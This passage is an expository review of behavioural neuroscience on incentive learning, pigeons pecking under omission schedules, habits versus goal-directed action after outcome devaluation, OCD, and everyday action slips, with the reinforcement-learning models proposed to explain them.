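This need to experience an outcome in a new state before adjusting how hard to work for it is called incentive learning. It also applies when an outcome loses value, as with the rats that must taste a devalued food again before they stop working for it. It applies to sodium shortage as well. Robinson and Berridge cite reports of newly depleted rats that failed to do what would have got them salt, even though the same shortage can make a rat gnaw a cue for salt.

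Dayan and Berridge consider two explanations. One is that cues and actions may draw on different systems. Drug studies offer some support for this, since blocking dopamine weakens the pull of a cue but leaves incentive learning intact. The other is that a single model may serve both. Daw and colleagues suggest that tasting makes a plan certain enough to override a cached value. With a single model, tasting would then matter more for actions than for cues, because a rat planning an action must also judge whether the action will work.

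A third proposal is that the brain makes two kinds of forecast, which differ in how far ahead they reach. One is a general estimate of how well things will go, which the brain learns from experience and can attach to actions many steps before the reward. The other kind predicts particular bodily events, such as a salty taste, and fades within seconds or after a few intervening steps. Inborn circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem respond to a forecast of salt according to the body's need for it. In the salt experiment, the lever stayed out for eight seconds and the squirt came as it withdrew, so the forecast was strong. A rat working for a drink has to press a lever, walk to a tray and open a flap. According to this proposal, the forecast of the drink is too weak at the lever to affect the choice, so the rat relies on the general estimate, which does not reflect the rat's new state.

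An accidental finding in one of Balleine's experiments supports this. His rats had to press a lever and then push open a flap to reach the food. Rats that had trained hungry and never eaten this food when full pressed the lever often when tested full, but did not go through the flap. Rats that had trained full pressed slowly when tested hungry, but opened the flap often. Opening the flap therefore depended on the rat's current hunger, while pressing the lever depended on its past experience with the food. The smell of food behind the flap could explain this, but a later study of the effect also found that incentive learning mattered more for the action further from the food.

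Dickinson reports a similar experience from a holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon and was sick that night from too much wine. The next morning he set out to find more watermelon, and felt no nausea until he saw the stalls.

In 1983 Dickinson and a colleague found an apparent counterexample. Rats newly depleted of salt pressed a lever more if they had drunk salt water in the same cage, even though they had to walk to the drink and had not tasted salt since the depletion. For some of the rats, the lever had opened the door to the salt water. For others, it had opened the door to plain water, and the salt door had opened by itself. Both groups pressed equally often, so the lever's connection to salt did not explain the pressing. More likely, being in a place they associated with salt excited the rats, and the lever was the obvious thing to act on.

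The timing proposal came after the results it explains, and the experiments differ in more than timing. The rat has to work for the liquid in one experiment but receives it directly into its mouth without doing anything in the other. A direct test would put a delay between the salt lever and the salt. If the proposal is right, the lever should then lose much of its sudden attraction.

### Cues for food after a large meal

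Recent studies have tested whether ordinary fullness changes the response to a food cue as quickly. In *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* (2024), Robke, Arbab and colleagues measured dopamine in rats' nucleus accumbens while a five-second tone signalled a food pellet. Halfway through a session, the rats spent half an hour with as many of the same pellets as they wanted, with ordinary chow, or with no food. The experimenters then played the tone three times without delivering food. After a meal of pellets, the tone triggered less dopamine release the first time it played, but after chow the drop was clear only from the second tone.

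A cached value should not fall until the rat has experienced the tone and the food together in its new state. (Most of the rats had both kinds of meal on different days, though, so by the second they had already heard the tone when full.) But if dopamine relied on a model that identifies the reward, the pellet meal should have had a larger effect than the chow, and the two meals had similar effects overall. Robke and colleagues conclude that dopamine follows neither scheme exclusively.

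Their other results also fit the κ formula poorly. The pellet itself triggered as much dopamine release after the meal as before it, and once pellets again followed the tone, the response to the tone recovered within two pairings. The rats can't have become hungry again that fast, so if fullness had been holding κ down, the response should have stayed low.

Pool, Pauli and colleagues (2023), in *Neural substrates of parallel devaluation-sensitive and devaluation-insensitive Pavlovian learning in humans*, scanned the brains of 29 people who had learned that certain pictures predicted a sweet or a salty snack on the left or right of a screen. The participants then ate one of the snacks until they found it less pleasant. During the test, black patches hid the snacks to prevent relearning. People's pupils responded less to pictures that predicted the snack they had tired of. Activity in part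 of the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, also depended on whether the expected snack was still worth having. Pool and colleagues had chosen that region because its activity tracked reward prediction errors, which supposedly train cached values, and they had expected its response not to depend on the snack's current value.

After the meal, participants still looked toward the side where the unwanted snack would appear, with no clear change from before. They may have done so because the picture still correctly predicted the snack's location, which they had to report as fast as they could, rather than because they were drawn to the snack.

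## Pigeons that peck a key when pecking cancels their food

Gnawing the salt lever had no effect on what the rats received. Pigeons also peck at a light that predicts food, and some keep pecking even when each peck cancels the food.

### Autoshaping and the omission schedule

In 1968, Brown and Jenkins wanted to get pigeons to peck a key without training them by hand. They lit the key for a few seconds and then delivered grain to a feeder below it, whether or not the bird had pecked. Lewon and Domjan (2026), in *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, report that 68 of the 70 pigeons pecked the key within 160 trials, and most first pecked between trials 20 and 40. Birds that received the grain before the light, or at unrelated times, did not reliably peck. This procedure, called autoshaping, gets pigeons to peck sooner than rewarding them only when they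 peck.

Accidental reward could explain every peck except the first, since a bird that happens to peck just before the grain arrives might learn that pecking brings food. An omission schedule removes this possibility by cancelling the reward whenever the animal responds. Sheffield had earlier tried this with salivating dogs, and one dog, Vicki, kept salivating through 800 trials even though she lost food by doing so.

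Williams and Williams applied the schedule to pigeons in 1969. The key lit up for six seconds and then grain came, but a peck turned off the light at once and cancelled the grain. All ten birds trained under this rule from the start began to peck, and nine persisted. Other birds, which had first received food for pecking, pecked only slightly less under the new rule and continued for more than a thousand trials.

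A pigeon lost one feeding on each trial in which it pecked. Of the 13 birds, only P19 lost less than 10 per cent of its food. Nine lost between 10 and 47 per cent, and the other three lost at least 47 per cent.

Pecking might still have brought a reward other than food. On trials without a peck, the light went out just as the grain arrived, so the light going out could itself have become rewarding. A peck turned the light off immediately. Schwartz tested this explanation with four hungry pigeons in *The role of positive conditioned reinforcement in the maintenance of keypecking* (1972). The key now stayed lit while the birds ate, and for two of them a peck no longer turned it off. All four kept pecking, on 47 to 66 per cent of trials, and the two whose pecks had no effect on the light pecked the most.

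### A bonus for pecking

*The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will* (Dayan, Niv and colleagues, 2006) describes a simple reinforcement learner that behaves like these birds. It stores three numbers and adjusts them toward what it receives, counting food as 1 and no food as 0. The first, v, is the food that the lit key predicts, and it changes after every trial. The second, q(withhold), changes only after trials on which the bird holds back, and the third, q(peck), only after trials on which it pecks. With experience, q(withhold) approaches 1 and q(peck) approaches 0, while v approaches the share of trials on which the bird holds back, since those are the trials that end in food.

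A learner that chose by the two action values would nearly always hold back. Dayan and colleagues add a bonus for pecking, proportional to v:

Strength of withholding = (1 − ω)(q(withhold) − v)

Strength of pecking = (1 − ω)(q(peck) − v) + ωv

The weight ω, between 0 and 1, sets how much the bonus counts relative to the learned action values. The brackets subtract v, the value the situation usually brings, from the value of each action. Since v is the same for both actions, subtracting it doesn't affect the choice. Only the last term, the bonus, favours one action over the other regardless of what the actions have earned. Pecking gets the bonus because pigeons naturally peck things that predict food.

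The bird then chooses by chance, weighted toward the stronger action:

Chance of withholding = 1 / (1 + e^(−μD))

D is the strength of withholding minus the strength of pecking, and μ sets how reliably the bird takes the stronger action. When D is 0, the bird is equally likely to peck or withhold.

Suppose the bird has learned both action values perfectly, ω is 2/3 and μ is 5. The action values then favour withholding by (1 − 2/3) × (1 − 0), or 0.33. The bonus for pecking depends on how much food the key currently predicts.

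| Food the key predicts (v) | Advantage of withholding | Bonus for pecking | Chance of a peck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 50% |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 16% |

A bird that never pecked would always be fed, so the key would predict food perfectly and the bird would start to peck on 84 per cent of trials. Because a peck cancels the food, each one lowers v. With a learning rate of 0.1, one peck lowers v from 1 to 0.9, a second in a row lowers it to 0.81, and the urge to peck weakens. If the bird always pecked, it would never be fed, v would fall to 0, and with no bonus left it would mostly hold back. Then the food would return, and the key would become attractive again. The two tendencies balance when v is 0.5, where the bird pecks on half the trials and eats on the other half.

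With μ still at 5, the bird settles into pecking on about 5 per cent of trials when the weight ω is 0.2 and on about 62 per cent when ω is 0.8. Even when ω is 1 and the action values have no influence, it pecks on only about 76 per cent of trials, because the urge to peck depends on food that pecking cancels.

The model's main contribution is to show how a response that never earns food can last indefinitely in an animal that learns perfectly well from reward. Matching a particular bird's rate of pecking is less impressive, because ω is free to vary. The pecking of Williams and Williams's birds rose and fell, as it would if losing food weakened the urge to peck and regaining food restored it. But Schwartz pointed out that the same pattern would appear if the birds were pecking to turn off the light, so it only weakly supports the model.

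Dayan and colleagues expect ω to be fairly high in most animals. Evolution has had a long time to favor animals that approach signs of food, and outside a laboratory, approaching these signs rarely makes the food disappear.

### Pigeons that stopped

Not all pigeons keep pecking. Sanabria and colleagues (2006), in *Negative automaintenance omission training is effective*, put twelve pigeons on an omission schedule for 17 to 27 sessions. Before that, some had received about 15 sessions of ordinary autoshaping, some about 200, and some a few sessions in which pecking earned food. Pecking almost disappeared in every group, falling to an average of 1.3 pecks a minute, about the rate at which pigeons peck a key that has stopped predicting food.

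The procedures differed in two obvious ways, and neither explains the result well. All of Sanabria's birds had earlier training, while most of Williams and Williams's had none, but the birds that Williams and Williams did train beforehand kept pecking for more than a thousand trials. In Sanabria's study the key also stayed lit for a fixed time after a peck, so a bird could peck repeatedly in one trial. But Schwartz had kept the key lit after a peck for two birds, and they pecked on about two-thirds of trials. This evidence is limited, because there were only two birds and their key also stayed lit during the meal.

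Sanabria's result counts against any claim that pigeons in general cannot stop pecking. Some birds keep pecking for as long as anyone has tested them, losing a large part of their food, but others stop. The result does not challenge autoshaping itself, or the finding that pigeons will start to peck even when no peck has ever been followed by food.

### Sign-trackers and goal-trackers

Rats differ in a similar way. When a lever signals that food is about to arrive in a tray, some rats, called sign-trackers, approach the lever and handle it more and more eagerly. Others, called goal-trackers, go to the tray and wait. In ordinary autoshaping both kinds of rat get all the food, but on an omission schedule sign-trackers lose food when they handle the lever.

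*Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* (Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi, 2014) suggests that Williams and Williams had mostly sign-trackers and Sanabria mostly goal-trackers. Its simulated pigeon combines two systems. A model-based system predicts what each action will lead to, and favours going to the feeder or at least leaving the key alone. A model-free system stores a value for each object, such as the key or feeder, and pushes the bird toward whichever has the higher value. The key gains value whenever food follows it and loses value whenever a peck cancels the food. Lesaint and colleagues assume that the feeder's value stays low because it is always in view, including during the long stretches when it is empty.

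In the simulation, the model-free system had a weight of 0.9 in sign-trackers and 0.2 in goal-trackers. The sign-trackers lost almost half of the 50 feedings available in each session and did not improve. The goal-trackers pecked a few times and then stopped, as P19 and Sanabria's birds did.

Lesaint and colleagues chose the weights by hand to fit results they already knew. Their explanation also requires nearly all the birds in one study to have been sign-trackers and nearly all those in the other to have been goal-trackers, which is unlikely to happen by chance if both kinds were common. They note that differences in breeding, housing or training could have produced such a split, but nobody in either study sorted the birds beforehand. If the explanation is right, pigeons that head for the feeder during ordinary autoshaping should be the ones that later stop pecking under omission.

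The model does better with another of Williams and Williams's experiments. They added a second key that lit up and went dark together with the first, but that the birds could peck without losing food. The birds mostly pecked this harmless key, and when the experimenters swapped the two keys' roles without warning, the birds soon switched. In the model, this happens because food always follows the harmless key but follows the other only when the bird leaves it alone, so the harmless key acquires the higher value. A third key stayed lit all the time, so, like the feeder, it was in view even when no food was coming. The birds pecked it when it was the only key, but they preferred either of the others.

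### Do the birds know what pecking costs?

A pigeon that had never learned that pecking cancels its food would just be making a mistake. Pigeons that switch to the harmless key may still not have learned this, since a bird could switch only because it prefers the key that more often came before food.

Schwartz and Williams ran a better test in *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*. The same pigeons saw a red key on some trials and a white key on others. A peck at the red key cancelled the food, while a peck at the white key did nothing. The experimenters matched how often food followed the two colours, so both keys predicted food equally well. The birds pecked the red key less, so they had learned something about what pecking did. This reduced their pecking but did not stop it.

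Schwartz and Williams (1972), in *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon*, distinguish very brief pecks, which seem to come from the pigeon's normal way of feeding, from longer ones. Rewarding the longer pecks changed how often they occurred, but rewarding the brief ones did not. When pecking cancelled the food, almost all the pecks were brief. Perhaps the birds had given up the pecks that are controlled by their consequences, leaving mostly the brief ones. The model of Dayan and colleagues does not distinguish between the two kinds of peck.

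Other animals have similar trouble when they have to move away from food to get it. Dayan and colleagues cite an experiment in which chicks could reach their food only by running away from it, and never learned to do so. They also describe dogs that saw food behind a curved fence. Those released at a distance ran around the fence, while those released close to it ran straight at the food and got stuck. Animals trained to drop an object down a chute for food sometimes succeeded at first, then gradually became unable to let go of it.

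The effect is milder in people. Huys, Cools and colleagues (2011), in *Disentangling the Roles of Approach, Activation and Valence*, had 46 people learn which pictured mushrooms to collect and which to reject for small sums of money. Later the mushrooms appeared against patterns that had come before a gain or a loss. Patterns linked to gains made people more likely to move the cursor onto a mushroom and less likely to throw one away, and patterns linked to losses did the opposite. General excitement doesn't explain this, because it would have increased both actions. But nobody had told the participants how the patterns would affect their earnings, so some may have taken a gain-linked pattern as a hint that the mushroom was good, which would produce the same results.

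The rat with the spoiled food had an outdated stored value, but in the model of Dayan and colleagues, a pigeon with long experience of the omission schedule has accurate values. It values withholding at 1 and pecking at 0, which is what they earn, and it correctly estimates how often food follows the light. It pecks anyway, because its prediction of food produces an urge to approach, regardless of what approaching does. Dayan and colleagues stress that both parts of their model are directed at getting the same food, and that the Pavlovian part just has very few responses for getting it.

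## Rats and people who keep working for an outcome they no longer want

A rat presses a lever only after learning that pressing brings food, so at first its pressing depends on the food. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed the outcome devaluation test to find out whether this dependence lasts.

### Overtrained rats

In 1982 Adams trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. Some rats made 100 rewarded presses and others made 500. Adams then gave some rats in each group a drug that made them ill after eating the pellets. When the rats got the lever back, pressing it no longer produced pellets. Among the rats with 100 rewarded presses, those that had learned to associate the pellets with illness pressed less than those that had not. Among the rats with 500 rewarded presses, the illness made no clear difference.

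The reward schedule also matters. On a ratio schedule, the rat gets a pellet after a certain number of presses, so pressing twice as fast brings twice as much food. On an interval schedule, a pellet becomes available after some time and the next press delivers it, so pressing faster brings almost no extra food. Dickinson and colleagues found that devaluing the food reduced pressing less in rats trained on interval schedules. Perhaps a rat adjusts its pressing to the food's value only while it notices that pressing more brings more food.

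Long training does not always have this effect. The clearest habits come from rats trained with one lever and one food. Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, point out that many experiments found no habit even after extensive practice, including a classic study in which rats learned two actions that each earned a different food. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, cite a later finding that rats stay sensitive to devaluation if they can choose between two responses during training.

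*Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies* summarises experiments on two neighbouring parts of the striatum, a large structure deep in the forebrain. Rats with damage to the outer part, the dorsolateral striatum, do not form habits and continue to press according to what the food is worth. Disrupting dopamine there has the same effect. Damage to the inner part, the dorsomedial striatum, impairs goal-directed action instead. The brain can therefore lose one kind of control and keep the other, which would be hard to explain if a single system became less flexible with practice.

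The lesions do not show that control moves from one region to the other during training. Vandaele, Mahajan and colleagues (2019), in *Distinct recruitment of dorsomedial and dorsolateral striatum erodes with extended training*, recorded from both regions in rats and found that the difference in their activity faded as training went on. If control were moving between the regions, we might expect that difference to grow.

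### Why practice might favour cached values

Daw and colleagues proposed that the brain acts on either the cached value or the planned one, whichever is less uncertain. Their proposal explains why habits should need long training.

Early in training, the cached value is less reliable than planning. It starts as a guess, and for an action several steps from food it depends on other cached values that are also still guesses. Planning makes better use of a small amount of experience, because anything the rat learns about one step immediately affects its evaluation of every action that leads there. But more experience does not remove the errors that build up during planning, so with enough practice the cached value becomes more reliable.

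Suppose that after n rewarded presses the uncertainties are

Cached value: 100/n

Planned value: 20/n + 0.4

The 0.4 stands for the errors of the search itself. These numbers are invented and chosen so that the switch falls between Adams's two groups.

| Rewarded presses | Uncertainty of cached value | Uncertainty of planned value | Which controls the lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 1.4 | Planned |
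| 100 | 1 | 0.6 | Planned |
| 200 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Either |
| 500 | 0.2 | 0.44 | Cached |

The search is shorter, and its errors smaller, for an action only one step from the food. Replacing 0.4 with 0.1 moves the switch from 200 presses to 800. Going to the food should therefore stay goal-directed for longer than pressing the lever. This fits the rats described earlier, whose flap-opening followed their current hunger while their lever-pressing did not.

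The account explains the behavior of rats with two levers less well. Dividing the same amount of practice between two actions gives the rat less experience of each, so habits should form more slowly, but they should still form eventually. If no habit appears, an experimenter can always say that the rats needed more training, unless the two uncertainties can be measured independently.

### Looking for the same effect in people

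People can adjust to devaluation. Dolan and Dayan describe an experiment in which people received a moderate amount of training on two actions that earned different foods, then ate one of the foods until they wanted no more. Afterward, they chose the action for that food less often.

In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues reported that longer practice removed this adjustment. Participants lay in a brain scanner and pressed keys for M&Ms and corn chips, each signalled by a different abstract picture. A reward became available every ten seconds on average. Sixteen people trained for one day and 15 for three, and then everyone ate one snack until it was no longer pleasant. In a later test, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, while the three-day group kept pressing. Activity in the putamen, the human counterpart of the rat's dorsolateral striatum, had increased over training.

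This experiment was the only one that had produced habits in people by overtraining when de Wit and colleagues published five failed attempts to induce habits, from studies they had run between 2011 and 2016.

| What people worked for | Number of people | Amounts of practice compared |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a shock to the wrist | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal |
| Avoiding a loud noise in one ear | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal |
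| Coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per signal |
| M&Ms and corn chips | 64 | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses |
| M&Ms and popcorn | 51 | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses |

In the first experiment, a white square on one side of the screen warned of a shock to the wrist on that side, and pressing a foot pedal in time prevented it. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist in front of the participant. Responses to the warning for that wrist fell by 74 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for the wrist that was still connected. Longer practice did not significantly change this.

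The noise experiment came closest to showing a habit. People with 48 trials of practice distinguished less sharply between the noise they still had to avoid and the one they did not than people with only 4 trials. But people with 96 trials did no worse than those with 4, although we would expect a habit to grow with practice. In the third experiment, a pretend stock-market crash made some coins costly to collect. When tested, the same people performed almost identically on signals they had practised for one day and signals they had practised for three.

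The last two experiments repeated Tricomi's with 64 and 51 people. If the original effect was as large as it appeared, 16 people would have been enough for an 80 per cent chance of finding it again. In both experiments, people pressed less for the snack they were tired of, however long they had trained.

Tricomi's three-day group may have kept pressing because they were less aware that they could stop. Her participants heard only on the first day that they need not press for a snack they did not want. The one-day group took the test that same day, and the three-day group took it two days later. De Wit and colleagues, who repeated the instruction every day, think this difference between the studies was probably minor. But it explains Tricomi's result at least as simply as a habit that formed in three days and that nobody could reproduce.

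Three days of practice may also be too few to form a habit. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took an average of 66 days to form a new everyday habit, with individuals taking from 18 to 254 days. So although de Wit and colleagues' failed experiments are good evidence that practice in these laboratory procedures does not strengthen habits, they are poor evidence that people rarely have habits.

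### Did the snack really lose its value?

The debate then shifted to people who keep pressing after very little practice. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) describes two more attempts to repeat Tricomi's experiment. Pool, who led the snack-picture study described earlier, ran one at several laboratories. Gera and colleagues ran the other in a brain scanner, in case the stress of scanning had helped to produce the original habits. Neither found an effect of longer training. But when the researchers sorted participants by how much their pressing had changed, they found that most people in both training groups had hardly adjusted. Both teams concluded that the task produced habits so readily that one day of training was enough.

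Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack. The participants did not have to eat it during the test, and someone who is full may still want food for later. The researchers point to a similar problem with smokers, who kept responding for cigarettes after smoking as much as they wanted because they knew they would want more later. Other participants may have pressed because they were bored or thought a higher score was better.

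To avoid this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues had 107 students press keys for diamonds and gold bars that were worth real money. One group trained for two blocks and the other for twelve blocks over three days. The students then read that collecting one of the treasures would now cost them money. Again, longer training did not produce more persistence. This time most people clearly adjusted, 40 of the 52 with long training and 31 of the 55 with short training. If one day of training had already created strong habits, the group with twelve blocks should not have been more flexible than the group with two.

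Those who adjusted less also tended to rate the costly treasure as less unpleasant, which suggests that some had misunderstood the change. The researchers reanalysed the data from the two snack studies and found that people whose liking for the snack had fallen less also changed their pressing less. The correlations were only 0.32 for the treasures, and 0.20 and 0.28 for the snacks, so failed devaluation probably explains only some of the persistence. Losing money also gives people a stronger reason to suppress a habit than feeling full does. The students could take their time, whereas experiments that force people to respond quickly have found more habitual errors after longer practice.

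Anyone who pressed to save the corn chips for later was doing what they wanted, so not everyone who kept pressing in the snack experiments was acting against their desires.

### Obsessive-compulsive disorder

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) may wash, check or repeat things many times even though they recognise that this is excessive. *Goal-directed learning and obsessive–compulsive disorder* traces the idea that these acts are runaway habits to Graybiel and Rauch, who proposed it in 2000 after noticing that the disorder seemed to involve the same brain regions as habits.

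Claire Gillan and colleagues used devaluation tasks to test patients. In one experiment, described in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026), patients learned the rewarded responses as well as healthy people did. But after the experimenters said that some outcomes were now worthless, patients kept responding for those outcomes more often than healthy people did. Another experiment used the warnings and foot pedals that de Wit and colleagues later borrowed. When the experimenters disconnected one of the shocks after three trials per warning, patients and healthy people did equally well. After 30 more trials, patients made more needless presses to avoid the disconnected shock than healthy people did.

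Either unusually strong habits or an unusually weak ability to override them could produce this behaviour. According to Schulz and Scheuber, if habits are too strong, patients should persist only after long practice and should still know which outcome each response earns. If goal-directed control is weak, they should persist after both short and long practice and have poor knowledge of the outcomes.

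Gillan's results partly support each explanation. The patients persisted in the shock task only after the extra practice, as the habit explanation predicts. But in the task with worthless outcomes, they knew less than healthy people about which response earned which outcome, and those who knew less persisted more. Persistence was not related to how well they had learned which response went with which signal. In a later scanning study, patients who persisted had unusual activity in the caudate, which includes the human counterpart of the rat's dorsomedial striatum, but not in the putamen.

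De Wit and colleagues suggest that practice may strengthen habits equally in everyone, but that healthy people override them while patients often cannot. This would fit all of these findings, including their own failures to produce habitual behavior in healthy people. However, those failures would also be expected if the practice had produced no habits to override.

Evidence from binge eating is similarly divided. *The role of habit in compulsivity* describes rats whose access to sweet condensed milk was restricted in a way that encourages bingeing. They later adjusted their behavior less when another food lost its value, and this was associated with changes in the dorsolateral striatum, as if their habits had become stronger. In people with binge-eating disorder, weaker planning was associated with differences in the volume of the caudate and part of the frontal cortex, but not the putamen.

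Which explanation is right affects whether patients are acting against a desire. They are if they respond despite knowing that the response produces an outcome they no longer want. But if they have not learned which outcome the response earns, they may just be making a mistake.

### Habits that store no value

So far, the explanation of habit has relied on cached values. In the stricter sense, a habit is just a link between a situation and a response. Psychologists have disagreed about whether the link grows stronger when reward follows the response (the "law of effect") or whether making the response is enough (the "law of exercise").

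Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, in *Habits without Values*, turned the second idea into a mathematical model, in which an animal strengthens whatever actions it has recently taken. The basic rule resembles the one for cached values, with the action in place of the reward:

H ← H + α(a − H)

H is the strength of the habit of taking a particular action in a particular situation. The number a is 1 if the animal takes that action and 0 if it does something else, and α is the learning rate. The bracket is an action prediction error, the difference between whether the animal took the action and how strongly the habit predicted it. The rule has no term for reward. With a learning rate of 0.1, a new habit has a strength of 0.1 after one press, 0.65 after ten and more than 0.99 after fifty.

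For the rat with the spoiled food, nine unrewarded presses were enough to lower the food lever's cached value below the water lever's. Under the repetition rule, each of those presses strengthens the habit or keeps it at full strength. The habit weakens only when something else, such as a goal-directed system that assigns value to water, makes the rat do something different.

| | Habit as cached value | Habit as repetition |
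|---|---|---|
| Pressing for a devalued food while no food comes | Continues at first | Continues |
| Effect of an unrewarded press on the habit | Weakens it | Strengthens it |
| Choice between a frequent action and a better-rewarded one | Favours the better-rewarded one | Favours the frequent one |
| What the animal learns from | Unexpected reward | Unexpected action |

Miller and colleagues show that their model reproduces the insensitivity to devaluation and the effect of reward schedules on how fast habits form. The model also explains why people and animals in choice experiments tend to repeat their last choice more often than its rewards would justify.

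Two papers provide some direct evidence that repetition affects what people do. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* found that how often people had made a choice affected how often they made it later, regardless of how well it had been rewarded, though reward had a larger effect. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* fitted a model to people's responses and found that practised sequences of actions grew stronger through repetition alone.

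Evidence against the cached-value view comes from studies that measured people's reliance on model-based and model-free learning in one task and their response to devaluation in another. If cached values make people persist, those who rely on them more should persist more. De Wit and colleagues cite three such studies. In all three, model-based learning predicted who would adjust after devaluation, but model-free learning did not. This counts against the idea that model-free learning is habit, but not decisively, because de Wit and colleagues' own failed attempts to induce habits suggest that devaluation tests in people mostly measure goal-directed control and barely measure habits of any kind.

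### A dopamine signal for unexpected actions

If repetition builds habits, the brain needs a signal that tracks what the animal does, regardless of what it gains. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) reports a candidate in mice. A mouse poked its nose into a central hole, heard a burst of mostly high or mostly low tones, and went left or right for a reward depending on which it heard. A fluorescent sensor measured dopamine in the ventral striatum and in the tail of the striatum, the region at the rear. In the ventral striatum, dopamine behaved like the familiar reward prediction error.

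Dopamine in the tail behaved as an action prediction error should. It rose when the mouse moved toward the side opposite the recorded half of the brain, but did not respond to the tones themselves or to rewards that were larger or smaller than the mouse expected. The response shrank as the mice learned the task, even after allowing for changes in speed and turning, so it did not reflect movement alone. It was also smaller when a mouse repeated the action it had last taken after the same sound. When the experimenters replaced a familiar sound with white noise, the same movement produced a larger response again.

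Greenstreet and colleagues then used light to release dopamine in the tail of the striatum when the mice chose one particular side. Over a session, the mice came to favour that side. The light did not make them more likely to choose it on the trial when the light came on, so the stimulation seems to have affected learning rather than the current movement. The mice did not seek out a place where they received the stimulation, which suggests it was not rewarding. After a larger natural burst of dopamine, a mouse was also more likely to repeat its choice and follow a similar path.

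A repetition system like this cannot learn the task by itself, because a mouse that begins by choosing at random would only learn to keep choosing at random. In the researchers' simulation, a reward-based system first finds the correct responses, and the repetition system copies them once they have become consistent. The results from the mice fit this sequence. Silencing neurons in the tail of the striatum had little effect early in training but disrupted choices more and more once the mice were right on over 65 per cent of trials.

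A habit that stores no value can therefore still form because of value, since the animal first repeated the action for the reward it earned. Once the habit has formed, a change in the reward does not alter it directly. Greenstreet and colleagues did not devalue the reward to test whether expert mice would persist, so the link between this signal and the habits of overtrained rats is still an inference. Other laboratories have found that dopamine in the same region also responds to threats, and Greenstreet and colleagues saw the same in their own mice. Separate groups of dopamine neurons may carry the two signals.

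### Defining habit by what it lacks

In many of these experiments, researchers call a response habitual if it persists after its outcome loses value. Robinson and Berridge object that this defines habit only by what it is not. An animal might persist for several reasons, and calling them all habit doesn't explain any of them. For example, excessive "wanting" could keep a response going. Tolman, who thought that overtrained rats would persist, proposed that practice narrows a rat's map of its surroundings and distorts its expectations. The rat would then still be pursuing a goal, but with a poor idea of what its actions lead to.

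Experiments with people strengthen the objection. Some participants kept responding because they still wanted the snack or misunderstood the instructions, and patients with OCD may keep responding because they do not know what outcome a response produces.

Some habit theorists reply by defining habits anatomically, as actions that the dorsolateral striatum controls. Robinson and Berridge answer that this region also contributes to "wanting". Rodents will work to have it stimulated, and cues motivate them less to pursue rewards after it is damaged. The lesion experiments show that overtrained rats need the region in order to persist, but they don't show whether it produces a habit or an urge.

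Another reply is to describe habits by the features they have. *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* defines them as associations in memory between a context and a response, so that the context brings the response to mind directly. A reviewer of *Action-sequence learning, habits and automaticity in obsessive-compulsive disorder* lists features that Balleine and Dezfouli proposed in 2019, including that habits are fast, take the same form each time and join separate movements into a single unit.

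These features help, but speed alone cannot distinguish a habit from a Pavlovian response. The pigeons that lost food by pecking made very brief pecks that reward did not control, and they had begun pecking without practice. Dependence on repetition is a better sign of habit, because neither a sudden craving nor an inborn tendency to approach food requires repeated practice of the action. Overtrained rats show this dependence when they have one lever and one food, but devaluation experiments in people have mostly failed to find it.

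## Everyday slips in which habit overrides intention

The psychologist Edwin Guthrie was once telling a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid a cigarette when the visitor pointed out that Guthrie was smoking. Guthrie had just finished an apple and, being used to smoking after eating, had lit a cigarette without noticing. Robinson and Berridge quote the story to illustrate the oldest idea of habit, a chain of responses that occurs when a person's attention is elsewhere.

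This was an action slip, in which Guthrie did something familiar instead of what he intended, without having changed his mind. Such slips are common in ordinary life, but laboratory experiments have mostly failed to make people persist with a response they no longer need, even after days of practice.

### Collecting slips

In the 1970s the British psychologist James Reason had volunteers keep diaries of their slips. *A diary study of action slips in healthy individuals* repeated the exercise with 189 people, who recorded an average of 6.4 slips in a week. People who felt more stressed did not record more. This is a little surprising, since *Absent without leave; a neuroenergetic theory of mind wandering* reports that slips are more common when people are tired or emotional. But diaries include only the slips that people notice and remember to write down, and stressed people may miss or forget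 more of theirs.

In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) examined about 1,000 incidents, including 200 he collected himself, others from Reason's work, and reports of pilots' errors. He sorted them by the stage at which the action seemed to go wrong.

| Stage | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forming the intention | The person misjudges the situation | Answering the phone by bellowing "Come in" |
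| Forming the intention | The intention is too vague about its target | Putting the lid of the sugar bowl on a coffee cup |
| Activating the steps | A more familiar routine takes over (a capture error) | Going to change for dinner and getting into bed |
| Activating the steps | Something in view prompts the act | Dialling the number on a nearby door instead of a phone number |
| Activating the steps | The intention fades | Staring into the fridge and wondering why |
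| Triggering the steps | A step comes out at the wrong moment | Counting steps on a run and answering "Good morning" with "Thirty-three" |

Norman gave no counts for each type because he thought they would mislead. Observers choose what to record, and many slips fit more than one type; the bellowed "Come in", for example, could also be a capture error. Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, says that leaving out a step is the most frequent error. He would expect this because a person can lose a step when planning a task, remembering the plan, carrying it out or checking it.

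Capture errors are the clearest cases of habit overriding intention. Norman's main example is a driver who means to stop at the fish shop, just off the usual route home. The routes to the shop and home are the same until one turning. If the plan to turn is not active enough at that point, the driver continues home without stopping for fish.

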